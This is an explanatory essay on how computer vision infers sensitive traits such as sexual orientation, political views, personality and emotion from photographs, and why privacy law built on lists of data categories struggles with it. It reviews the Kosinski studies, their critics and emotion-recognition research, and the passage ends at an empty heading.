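# Sensitive inferences from images: how computer vision strains privacy law built on categories of data

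## How privacy law sorts data, and what a vision model infers

Privacy law, which Europeans usually call data protection law, governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Many of these laws set stricter rules for a short list of categories, which lawyers call sensitive data. Most of these lists include health, religion, ethnicity, political opinion and sexual orientation, but a holiday photograph does not normally count as sensitive data.

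Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. A vision model can count cars or find a tumour in a scan. It can also draw an inference from a picture of a person, meaning a new claim about them that is not explicit in the picture. The claim may concern something privacy law lists as sensitive, such as an illness, or something no legislature has listed, such as a mood or a suspicious way of moving. In both cases, the organisation that holds the picture has an ordinary photograph until somebody runs a model on it. This creates a difficulty for laws that treat data according to its category.

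### Why the law keeps a list

The first treaty to list types of sensitive data was the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), known as Convention 108. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union. Article 6 of the convention covers data revealing racial origin, political opinions and religious or other beliefs, data on health or sexual life, and data on criminal convictions. Countries that joined could let computers process such data only where domestic law provided "appropriate safeguards".

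The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) concedes that the risk of harm generally depends on the context in which someone uses data, not on what the data contain, but it makes an exception for a few categories whose processing is "as such likely to lead to encroachments on individual rights". The drafters listed categories that every member state already considered especially sensitive, and left countries free to add more. Trade union membership was their example of a doubtful case, since one country might treat it as a privacy risk in itself and another only where it was closely tied to politics or religion. The computer files they had in mind were payrolls, social security records and medical files. In such files, a clerk has typed the sensitive fact into a field, so a rule about the field protects the fact.

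Article 8 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995) turned the list into a prohibition, requiring member states to ban the processing of special categories of data, subject to exceptions. It also added ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership to the list, and moved criminal convictions into a separate paragraph. *Data Protection Online: Alternative Approaches to Sensitive Data* cites the legal scholar Spiros Simitis for the view that the directive's makers accepted the categories without question.

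The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced the directive across the EU in May 2018. Its Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal a person's political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. It also prohibits processing genetic data and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data, which come from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits, are covered only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The list does not include age, sex or mood.

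Ten exceptions lift the ban. They include explicit consent, medical care, public health, scientific research, substantial public interest laid down in law, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The last exception raises the question of whether someone who posts a portrait online has also made public whatever a model can infer from it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining special category data* that an organisation needs one of the ten exceptions as well as the ordinary legal basis required for all processing of personal data. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

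Privacy laws in US states such as Virginia and Colorado contain similar lists and generally require consent before a company processes the listed data. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 instead defines sensitive information by the harm that its leak or misuse could cause, and gives examples including biometrics, religious belief, health and location.

A draft of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have changed the GDPR's treatment of special categories of data, but the European Commission dropped the change from its final proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that the chair of the umbrella group of European data protection authorities was "quite relieved" at the decision. Negotiations on the rest of the package continue. White, in *EU member states finalize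 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that national governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

Photographs fit all of these lists badly. A picture of a person often shows skin colour, and sometimes a headscarf or a plaster cast. If that were enough to make it sensitive, most pictures of people would be. Under the explanatory notes to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+*, the modernised treaty of 2018, pictures of people with thick glasses, a broken leg or burnt skin count as sensitive only when someone processes them for the health information in them. Footage that a shopping centre records solely for security generally does not count. The same file can therefore be sensitive at one time and not at another, depending on why its holder is processing it.

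### From a photograph to a verdict

Suppose a company wants to infer depression from profile photographs. The model receives each photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The layers of a neural network combine neighbouring numbers into features, first edges, then textures and shapes, and finally produce a list of hundreds or thousands of values that summarises the picture. The network learns these features in training instead of having them chosen by hand. Engineers show it many labelled photographs and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

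The labels matter most in this process. The company has to label each photograph with a stand-in for depression, perhaps whether the person scored above some cutoff on a questionnaire. Engineers call these labels the ground truth and use them both to train the model and to test it. If the questionnaire misses half of the depressed people who fill it in, the model learns to miss them too, and its test results will look no worse.

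For a new photograph, the trained model returns a score, say 0.71. To turn scores into claims about people, someone at the company has to choose a threshold, say 0.6, above which the software reports "depressed". A lower threshold catches more depressed people but also mislabels more people who aren't depressed, so choosing it means deciding who should bear the errors. Whoever reads the result may see neither the score nor the threshold.

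A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers typed questions about the images in words, often with no score attached. Its user does not need to collect labels for depression, because the model has already learned associations between pictures and words from a very large collection of both.

This procedure does not check whether faces contain any information about depression. Training finds whatever features of the pictures correlate with the labels. If the depressed people in the training set took more of their photographs indoors at night, dim light is a proxy, a feature that stands in for the attribute because the two are correlated. A model that relies on dim light can do well on test photographs from the same source, but it will fail on passport photographs, which all have the same lighting.

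A construct is what a system is supposed to measure, such as depression or the "engagement" that some classroom software estimates from students' expressions. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct. If students frown when they concentrate and the software marks frowning as disengagement, its validity is poor even if it detects frowns consistently, and more training data of the same kind would not improve it.

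Researchers often report a model's performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a random member of the target group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model that detects depression with an AUC of 0.8 scores a random depressed person above a random healthy person four times out of five.

People often misread the AUC as the share of a model's verdicts that are correct. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove writes in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that researchers could identify people's race from their Facebook likes 95% of the time, their party 85% of the time and their drug use with 65% accuracy. These figures match the AUCs that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). An AUC measures how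 often a model puts two people in the right order when one comes from each group, and nobody supplies such pairs outside a laboratory.

How often a verdict is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the attribute. Say that 5% of the company's users are depressed, and that its threshold catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else. (If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, which most papers would call good.) Among 10,000 users, the model correctly flags 400 of the 500 who are depressed, and wrongly flags 1,900 of the 9,500 who are not. Only 17% of the people it calls depressed are depressed. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of positive verdicts that are right is

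*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

On a test set with equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, the same model at the same threshold gives 80%. Many experiments use balanced sets like this, so their headline figures are weak evidence of how a model would perform on a street or in a staff directory.

### What people agreed to, and what comes out

Privacy notices describe the data an organisation collects, and people consent to that collection, usually without reading the notice. Solove argues that inference defeats this arrangement in two ways: the notice does not describe the inferred facts, and because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts, it is nearly impossible to decide in advance which data need stricter rules. His example is the American retailer Target, whose customers thought they were disclosing only what they had bought. By 2012, Target was using an algorithm to identify pregnant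 customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins.

The notes to the Council of Europe's modernised convention require consent to be specific and informed, with a separate decision for each purpose. They allow for a person to agree to the use of location data and refuse the use of health data. By that standard, consent to store a photograph is not consent to infer an illness from it. But the rule only protects people if somebody notices the inference, and the person in the photograph has no way to see it happen. The organisation may not know what a better model will infer from its pictures next year, so it cannot write an accurate notice today. European courts have since widened the category by holding that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly can fall under Article 9, but this does not make the inference easier to detect.

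Members of the dating site OkCupid uploaded photographs to meet people. The AI company Clarifai then used pictures from the site to build a service that estimates the age, sex and race of faces. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as "secondary use", the use of data for a new purpose without consent. Of the three attributes, only race is on the GDPR's list of special categories.

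### Exposed, mislabelled or sorted

A correct inference can expose private information. According to a well-known story about Target's algorithm, a father complained about baby advertisements sent to his household before learning that his teenage daughter was pregnant. Data protection law gives people a right to correct false data, but that right doesn't help when the inference is true.

If a model wrongly infers that an applicant is depressed, an employer who believes it will treat the applicant accordingly, and the applicant may never learn why they were not hired. The right to correction applies, at least in theory, but it is easier to use against a wrong date of birth than against a score of 0.71 for a trait that the person would have to prove they lack.

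Sorting people harms them as a group, whether or not any particular label is right. Lee and colleagues mention the security company Verkada, whose cameras can filter the people they record by gender and colour of clothing. Whoever runs these cameras in a building can decide to watch the women, and every woman who enters is subject to that decision, even if the software labels some of them as men. Individual rights of access and correction do little to address this harm. Convention 108 let states extend its protection to "groups of persons", but it listed them alongside associations, companies and foundations, which are a different kind of group from people who have only a classifier's output in common.

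A more accurate model mislabels fewer people, but it correctly reveals the sensitive traits of more people and still sorts them into categories. Much of the disagreement about these systems arises because critics are concerned about different harms. Some object that the inferences are baseless, while others object that they are accurate enough to expose people.

The taxonomy by Lee and colleagues bears on both objections. They took 321 privacy incidents involving AI from a public database of AI controversies, as of August 2023, and compared them with a general taxonomy of privacy harms that Solove published in 2006, before modern machine learning. For each incident they asked whether AI had created the risk, made it worse or left it unchanged. In 298 of the 321, AI had created or worsened at least one risk. Eleven of their twelve types of risk have a counterpart in Solove's taxonomy. The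 twelfth is the use of AI to infer personality, social or emotional attributes from a person's physical attributes, which they call phrenology or physiognomy after the discredited practices of reading character from the skull and the face. They found it in 27 incidents.

Lee and colleagues separate physiognomy from "aggregation", Solove's term for combining scattered data to learn something new, as in the Target case. Aggregation usually starts from things people do and can to some extent control. A shopper can pay cash for lotion, but she can't change her face at will. Lee and colleagues also hold that aggregation starts from facts, whereas physiognomic claims about inner character are "new and unfounded". This second reason is weaker. "Unfounded" fits software that predicts criminality from facial images, but their 27 incidents also include software that predicts age and ethnicity, which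 are partly visible and which models can often estimate. The definition depends on what goes into the model and what kind of claim comes out, so whether the claim is sound has to be settled case by case. The 27 incidents also don't show how common the practice is, since the database records what journalists found worth reporting.

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading conference in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to Nature Asia (2025), the number of papers that fed into surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people.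 The United States and China produced by far the most papers of this kind. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, ranks Microsoft first among institutions, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

The conference grew a great deal over those decades, which explains some of the fivefold rise. Growth would not explain the change in subject matter that Kalluri and colleagues also found, from generic papers in the 1990s towards the analysis of people and their behaviour in the 2010s. They add that many papers obscure this focus on people by calling them "objects". Still, "data about human beings" is a broad measure that would presumably include a system that finds pedestrians so that a car can brake, as well as one that guesses what a pedestrian believes.

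## Sexual orientation and political views guessed from faces

The GDPR treats sexual orientation and political opinions as special categories of data, though a portrait doesn't normally show either explicitly. Since 2017 the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had earlier inferred private traits from Facebook likes, has published experiments at Stanford University using software to infer both from people's faces. Much of the dispute that followed is about whether the software responds to things people can easily change, such as their glasses, or things they can't, such as the shape of their jaws.

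### The dating-site experiment

Yilun Wang and Kosinski published *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* in 2018 and have since defended it in a long author note. They collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website and used each person's stated orientation as the ground truth. The sample included only white people and excluded anyone who said they were bisexual.

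The original experiment used VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, rather than training a new one to recognise gay faces. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria that repeated the experiment with new photographs, describes the steps. Software crops each photograph to the face. VGG-Face turns the crop into 4,096 numbers, which are normally used to check whether two pictures show the same person. A statistical routine compresses these to 500. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, then learns a weight for each number and combines the weighted numbers into a probability that the person is gay.

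Wang and Kosinski's use of an existing network was part of their argument. They say they did not build a tool for detecting gay people, and that the numbers that ordinary face recognition software produces already contain information about sexual orientation. If they are right, the face templates in an office entry system could reveal the staff's sexual orientation, although nobody collected them for that purpose.

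With one photograph per person, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges viewing the same pictures scored 0.61 and 0.54.

### How many of the flagged men are gay

The 0.91 for five photographs is an AUC, not the share of men the model labels correctly, a distinction Wang and Kosinski themselves blur. Some critics objected that calling everybody straight would be right 93% of the time, and Wang and Kosinski concede in their author note that this beats the model's 91%. But the 93% is a share of correct labels, and calling everybody straight has an AUC of only 0.5.

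Suppose someone runs the one-photograph model on 1,000 men, 50 of whom are gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 means that a threshold can be set to classify 73% of each group correctly. The model would then flag about 37 of the 50 gay men as gay, along with about 256 of the 950 straight men, so only about one in eight of the 293 flagged men would be gay.

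Wang and Kosinski give a much more alarming example. They take 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. A random 100 would include about seven gay men. Both calculations are sound, but theirs assumes more photographs of each man, a higher base rate and a stricter threshold. With one photograph of each man and the same bell curves as before, about 30 of the top 100 would be gay.

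The relevant calculation depends on who uses the model. An employer who screened every applicant at a moderate threshold would mostly flag straight men. A police force that wanted ten names would correctly identify nine gay men and miss 61 others, which it might accept. Leuner cites a 2017 count of at least eight countries where homosexual acts can carry the death penalty. In those countries, the straight man wrongly included in the ten would also be in danger.

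Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) also raise the base-rate problem in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. According to Leuner, they recommend that such a classifier report a third result when it is unsure, and they also consider two categories too crude for sexual orientation. A third result would keep the classifier from labelling many people in the middle of the ranking, but it would not protect those at the top.

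### Jaws, glasses and camera angles

Wang and Kosinski linked their results to prenatal hormone theory, the idea that same-sex attraction stems from unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb. The same exposure would supposedly give gay men slightly more feminine faces and lesbians slightly more masculine ones. Their main evidence was a second classifier that used only the positions of points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. With five photographs, it reached 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone, which is hard to change by grooming, gave 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

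An early version of the paper, quoted in The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*, called this "strong support" for the theory. The author note is more cautious and says that consistency with the theory does not prove it. But the note still uses the theory as evidence that the classifier is valid, which works only if no other explanation predicts the same pattern.

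Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, then AI researchers at Google, and Todorov, who studied face perception at Princeton, offered another explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that in Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures, which average many faces into one, the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the gay man seemed to wear glasses. So they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits.

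Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one wearing eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither wear it, is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on things like hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's classifier got 71% from one photograph of each woman. Guessing from height alone was right only 51% of the time, although the groups do differ in height.

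Habits also explain the survey results for men better than hormones do. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men had fainter beards and lighter skin because of their hormones. In the survey, straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties. Young straight men were also 39% more likely to work outdoors, which would explain some of the difference in skin tone.

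The survey shows that women's sexual orientation can be guessed from presentation as accurately as the classifier guessed it. It doesn't show that the classifier relied on presentation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no equivalent score for men, for whom Wang and Kosinski's result was much stronger.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the differences in jaw shape to camera angle. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suspected that straight men hold the phone lower and straight women hold it higher. The nostrils in the composites fit this explanation, although the researchers did not measure any angles.

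Wang and Kosinski reply that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person across different pictures, so it should concentrate on features that stay the same. They add that their classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs, and that it relied on the face and not the background. But VGG-Face's output also reflects expression and pose, which weakens the first argument. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the researcher Tom White used it to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and to pick out faces turned to the right without error in 576 test images. The Facebook test doesn't show that the classifier relied on fixed features either, because people choose their Facebook pictures as well. In an earlier study, human judges identified gay men from such pictures with 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

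Leuner's replication tested several of these ideas using 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from three dating sites, without limiting race or country. Given one photograph of a person, his version of the classifier scored 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. This confirmed that dating photographs contain information about orientation, but reversed the original finding that men were easier to classify. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's, which is some evidence against a theory based on jaw shape.

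Leuner then shrank each face to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which removes the shape of every feature. A classifier trained on these grids still scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, almost the same as one trained on the positions of the facial features. He suggests that make-up, lighting, differences between phones or the way each website compresses its images could explain this. Compression is a serious possibility in his data because all his straight subjects came from one general dating site, while more than 90% of the pictures of gay men and women he downloaded came from two sites that cater only to them. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell the websites apart.

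His other tests are less informative than his summary suggests. Balancing the gay and straight men for facial hair, and separately for glasses, barely changed the result, so neither alone explains it. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, but he had already discarded every picture in which the head was tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, which removed the steepest selfies.

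Leuner had only six photographs for testing deliberate changes in appearance, two each of Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell. Each person's two portraits had different combinations of glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle. Each of his three classifiers gave the same label to both pictures of a person. Leuner puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512 by treating every label as a coin toss, but a network designed to recognise the same person in two pictures will tend to give both pictures similar scores.

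Wang and Kosinski count a 2022 paper by another researcher, Dawei Wang, as a second successful replication, but its title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, is closer to their critics' position than to theirs. The results so far are strong evidence that software can infer orientation from pictures people post of themselves. They are poor evidence about facial structure, because people chose how to appear in those pictures.

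### Political orientation, outside and inside the laboratory

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied much the same procedure to pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, taken from Facebook and a dating website. For the American dating-site users, the AUC was 0.72, which Kosinski writes as 72%. People reach about 55% in similar tasks. Among Facebook users, the classifier reached 73%, compared with 66% for a 100-question personality questionnaire.

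Some of this accuracy comes from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell to between 65% and 71%.

He also left out everyone who did not call themselves liberal or conservative. On the dating website, that was half of the users, who described themselves as centrists, chose another label or did not know. A campaign that ran the classifier on all the users would get a score for each one, including the quarter who did not know their position.

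Kosinski tried to find out which features mattered. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and head position alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy. Facial expression alone reached 57%, and all the features he could name reached 59% together. This left most of the classifier's performance unexplained, and he accepted that better measurements of expression, pose and grooming might account for all of it.

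His next study therefore removed as many of these cues as possible. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people at a private American university for *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). The participants wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery and make-up, shaved, tied back their hair, and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. They also answered five questions about their politics.

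After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the classifier's predictions correlated with these answers at r = 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They compare this with how well job interviews predict success at work, which they put at 0.20. Their conversion equates the 2021 result of 72% with r = 0.38, and r = 0.22 with an AUC of about 0.63. The classifier's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everybody. Kosinski and colleagues point out that part of the drop from the earlier study may come from the much smaller training sample.

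The study also reports that human raters did about as well as the software, at r = 0.21, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker. It is the highest value in a very noisy series, and it comes from averaging 11 ratings for each of the 145 faces that had that many. A single rating per face gave 0.02, no better than guessing. Averaging 13 ratings also gave 0.02, because only 59 faces had that many.

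The best evidence that the classifier had found something general comes from politicians. The researchers applied a version trained only on the white participants to the profile pictures of 3,401 members of parliament and Congress. Its predictions correlated with their party at r = 0.13, an AUC of about 0.57. A quirk of the laboratory or of one university would probably not have carried over to these pictures. The only clear difference the researchers could describe in words was that liberals had slightly smaller lower faces.

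Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, show how easily a network can pick up cues other than facial features. They trained one on photographs of candidates in Danish local elections, cropped to the face and turned grey because red and blue stand for left and right in Danish politics. A map of the areas that influenced the network showed that it was still using the men's shirt collars. Removing the collars lowered its accuracy for men from 65% to 61%, the same as for women. (These figures are shares of correct labels, not AUCs.) The network also associated smiling, which is not a fixed feature of the face, with the right.

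Facial structure probably does contain some information about politics, but only a little, and researchers have not identified most of what makes everyday photographs more revealing. A stable facial feature also doesn't have to be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that diet, drinking, sunlight and how others treat someone could all connect a face with political views.

### Personality scores for business graduates

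Recruiters have a more obvious use for personality than for politics, and the GDPR does not list personality as a special category. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran the LinkedIn pictures of 96,000 MBA graduates through a model that scores faces on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These scores, which they call the Photo Big Five, predicted the rank of a graduate's business school, pay, seniority and promotion.

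In the version Guenzel and colleagues published in 2026, the scores predict careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background, and are only weakly related to test results. Each of these factors matters across thousands of graduates but does little to predict how well any one graduate will do.

It is also unclear whether the scores measure personality. Kosinski gives an AUC of only 0.64 for earlier software that inferred personality from faces. A correlation between the scores and pay doesn't show that they measure personality, because employers see faces too. If employers favour people who look confident, a model that detects a confident look will predict the graduates' salaries regardless of their actual personalities.

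Guenzel and colleagues found that graduates tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their faces, and that they earn more when the two match. This is some evidence that the earnings differences aren't only due to general attractiveness, which should help in every occupation. But employers who share an idea of what a banker looks like could produce the same pattern.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the writer is impressed by the paper but admits to being unable to say in simple terms what the five traits are, because this is machine learning. The Big Five have established definitions, so this is a problem of construct validity. If nobody can connect a "conscientiousness" score with conscientious behaviour, the word is only a label for whatever the model found in the pictures.

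Companies have already sold similar assessments. Slides on the study by Guenzel and colleagues quote the recruitment company HireVue as saying that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into attributes including social intelligence and personality traits. In their 2025 abstract, Guenzel and colleagues called the Photo Big Five suitable for wide adoption in hiring, partly because applicants would find it harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. They no longer recommend this in the 2026 abstract. In both versions, they warn of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average of people who resemble them, and of a threat to individual autonomy.

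### Does it matter if people can change the cue?

Facial features that an employer calls resistant to manipulation leave the applicant with less control. Kosinski has given this different weight at different times. In 2021 he wrote that the distinction between innate and transient features "matters relatively little" for privacy, since nobody can keep changing their expression and software would soon detect other cues. In the laboratory study, he and his colleagues argued that face recognition is more threatening than people had thought because stable features leave individuals with less control.

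Whether a classifier relies on presentation or bone structure matters most for people who hide their orientation. Wang and Kosinski studied people who had declared theirs on a dating site, which they acknowledge in their author note is a serious limitation. A gay man who has told nobody may dress and pose much like his straight friends. A classifier that relies on presentation could miss him, while one that relied on bone structure would still expose him. The dating-site studies can't show which would happen because they included no such people. But the stronger the evidence that classifiers rely on presentation, the less reason there is to think they could identify people who hide their orientation, who have the most to lose from exposure.

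The distinction is little comfort to people who are open about their orientation only in some settings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe presentation as a way of attracting the kind of attention people want, and someone who wants it from potential partners may not want it from an employer or a border guard. People also have to know about a cue to change it, and a Danish candidate is unlikely to have suspected that his collar was one. They can't control some cues, such as how a website compresses images. Wang and Kosinski add that many grooming choices are unconscious, so hiding them might mean changing how one lives.

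Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that the real problem is mass surveillance, which the East German secret police carried out with paper files. The motive is the same with or without software, but software makes it far easier to apply a stereotype to everybody, as Leuner notes in his discussion of the risks. Doing so also burdens people whom the stereotype doesn't fit, such as a straight woman who never wears eyeshadow.

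The EU now bans systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data. A jawline fits that term more easily than a pair of glasses or a photo reduced to 25 coloured squares, so the distinction may matter more to lawyers than to the people in the photographs.

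## Emotions read from facial expressions

Emotion recognition software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or bodies. Companies sell it for job interviews, meetings and call centres, and the operator of Britain's railway network has tried it on passengers. Its inferences are harder to check than those in Kosinski's work, where the people photographed had stated their sexual orientation or their politics. Nobody keeps a similar record of passing feelings like anger, and psychologists disagree about how much these show on the face. Most legal lists of sensitive data omit emotions.

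### From a face to the word "angry"

The software first finds the face in a picture and crops away the rest. Many systems then measure facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered "action units", each the visible effect of one muscle or group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the eyebrows, for example, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. The coding system only describes movements, and a separate table matches combinations of them to emotions. Lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips, for instance, are together listed as anger.

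*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces and feelings by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), reports that software agrees with expert human coders about facial movements more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions. On everyday images, accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms. Newer software probably does better, but even a perfect score would only show that it detects facial movements, not that it can tell what a person feels.

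Other systems learn their own features instead of using action units. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, describe one they helped build at Google. One neural network turns the face in each video frame into a list of numbers, and a second tracks how the numbers change, because an expression that looks like anger in a single frame may turn into surprise or confusion. The second network assigns a label such as "amusement" or "awe".

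Both kinds of system need labelled examples. Some collections use actors who pose an emotion on request, which assumes that actors agree on what an emotion such as anger looks like. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* casts doubt on this assumption. The study analysed photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

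Other collections use annotators, who look at a face and choose a word for it. Google gave its annotators no training, examples or definitions because it wanted to capture how an average person would perceive each expression. That is reasonable to study, but it is different from what the person in the video felt. Suppose the annotators label a photograph of a woman doing mental arithmetic "angry". The test then marks a model right for answering "angry" and wrong for answering "concentrating". A score of 95% means that the model nearly always agrees with the annotators, which is why Barrett and colleagues want researchers to write "agreement" instead of "accuracy".

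Researchers can also ask people what they feel. Self-reports are imperfect because some people struggle to put their feelings into words and others do not notice what they feel. But no bodily measurement can replace self-reports. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. A person's own account is therefore the best available ground truth for an emotion, but most commercial systems do not collect it.

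### Do people scowl when they are angry?

The table that maps action units to emotions comes from the theory of basic emotions, which Ekman did most to establish. According to this theory, happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust each evolved with a characteristic expression that people everywhere make and recognise. People don't always show it, because they control their faces and follow local rules about which feelings to display. Ekman tested the idea around the world, including among the Fore people of New Guinea. In one experiment, American students watched videos of nine Fore participants posing the six emotions and chose a word for each pose from a list of six. They identified happiness 73% of the time and anger 51%, but fear only 18%, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

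Ekman told Nature that he chose these six emotions because they have visible expressions and so could be studied, Scientific American reports. Shame and guilt have no obvious facial expression. Boredom and a poor attitude to work presumably don't either, though employers would rather know about these than about disgust.

Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and her four co-authors assessed the theory on reliability, meaning how often an angry person scowls, and specificity, meaning how far a scowl indicates only anger. Across the six emotions, people made the predicted expression in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% by emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett puts the figure for scowling in anger at about 25%. The rest of the time, angry people may cry,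 smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. A popular article that Pocket republished as *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives 35%, but includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

Specificity is largely unknown, because few studies report how often people scowl when they are not angry. There is some evidence about smiles. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced a "Duchenne smile", which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to be the genuine kind. All eight were interacting with someone at the time. In two such studies, whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

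Much of the apparent support for universal expressions comes from experiments in which people choose from a short list of emotion words. Given other options, people often call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed gasp that is supposed to show fear. Barrett and colleagues argue that facial movements carry meaning, but that this meaning depends heavily on the situation, and that software that reads the face alone is "at best incomplete".

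The 22% average comes from an early version of a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Durán and Fernández-Dols. Their final version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), therefore refines the evidence in the review but does not independently confirm it. They put the average rate at which an emotion and its full predicted expression occur together at 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions are counted. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression averages 0.30. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

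In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also argue that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded some relevant studies, such as those comparing the same person at different times.

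The two sides are answering different questions, one about whether expressions are associated with emotions and the other about whether they can reliably identify them. In a hypothetical call centre, staff are angry 5% of the time. They scowl in 25% of their angry moments and, because they also concentrate and squint at screens, in 10% of the others. The 10% is a guess, since the studies rarely measure it. Over 10,000 moments, a camera that detects every scowl will record 125 scowls of anger and 950 of something else. A scowl therefore raises the chance that someone is angry from 5% to about 12%, a real association that psychologists are right to find interesting. But if the camera reports every scowl as anger, nearly nine in ten of its reports will be wrong, and it will miss 375 of the 500 angry moments.

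Another argument for the theory further weakens the case for the software. In an earlier exchange with Barrett, the psychologist Dacher Keltner and a co-author cited an experiment by Ekman and Friesen on Japanese and American participants. Both groups made the predicted expressions in private, but their expressions differed in public. If people show their feelings mainly when they think nobody is watching, an employer's camera will mostly record the expressions they choose to show.

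### Six million videos

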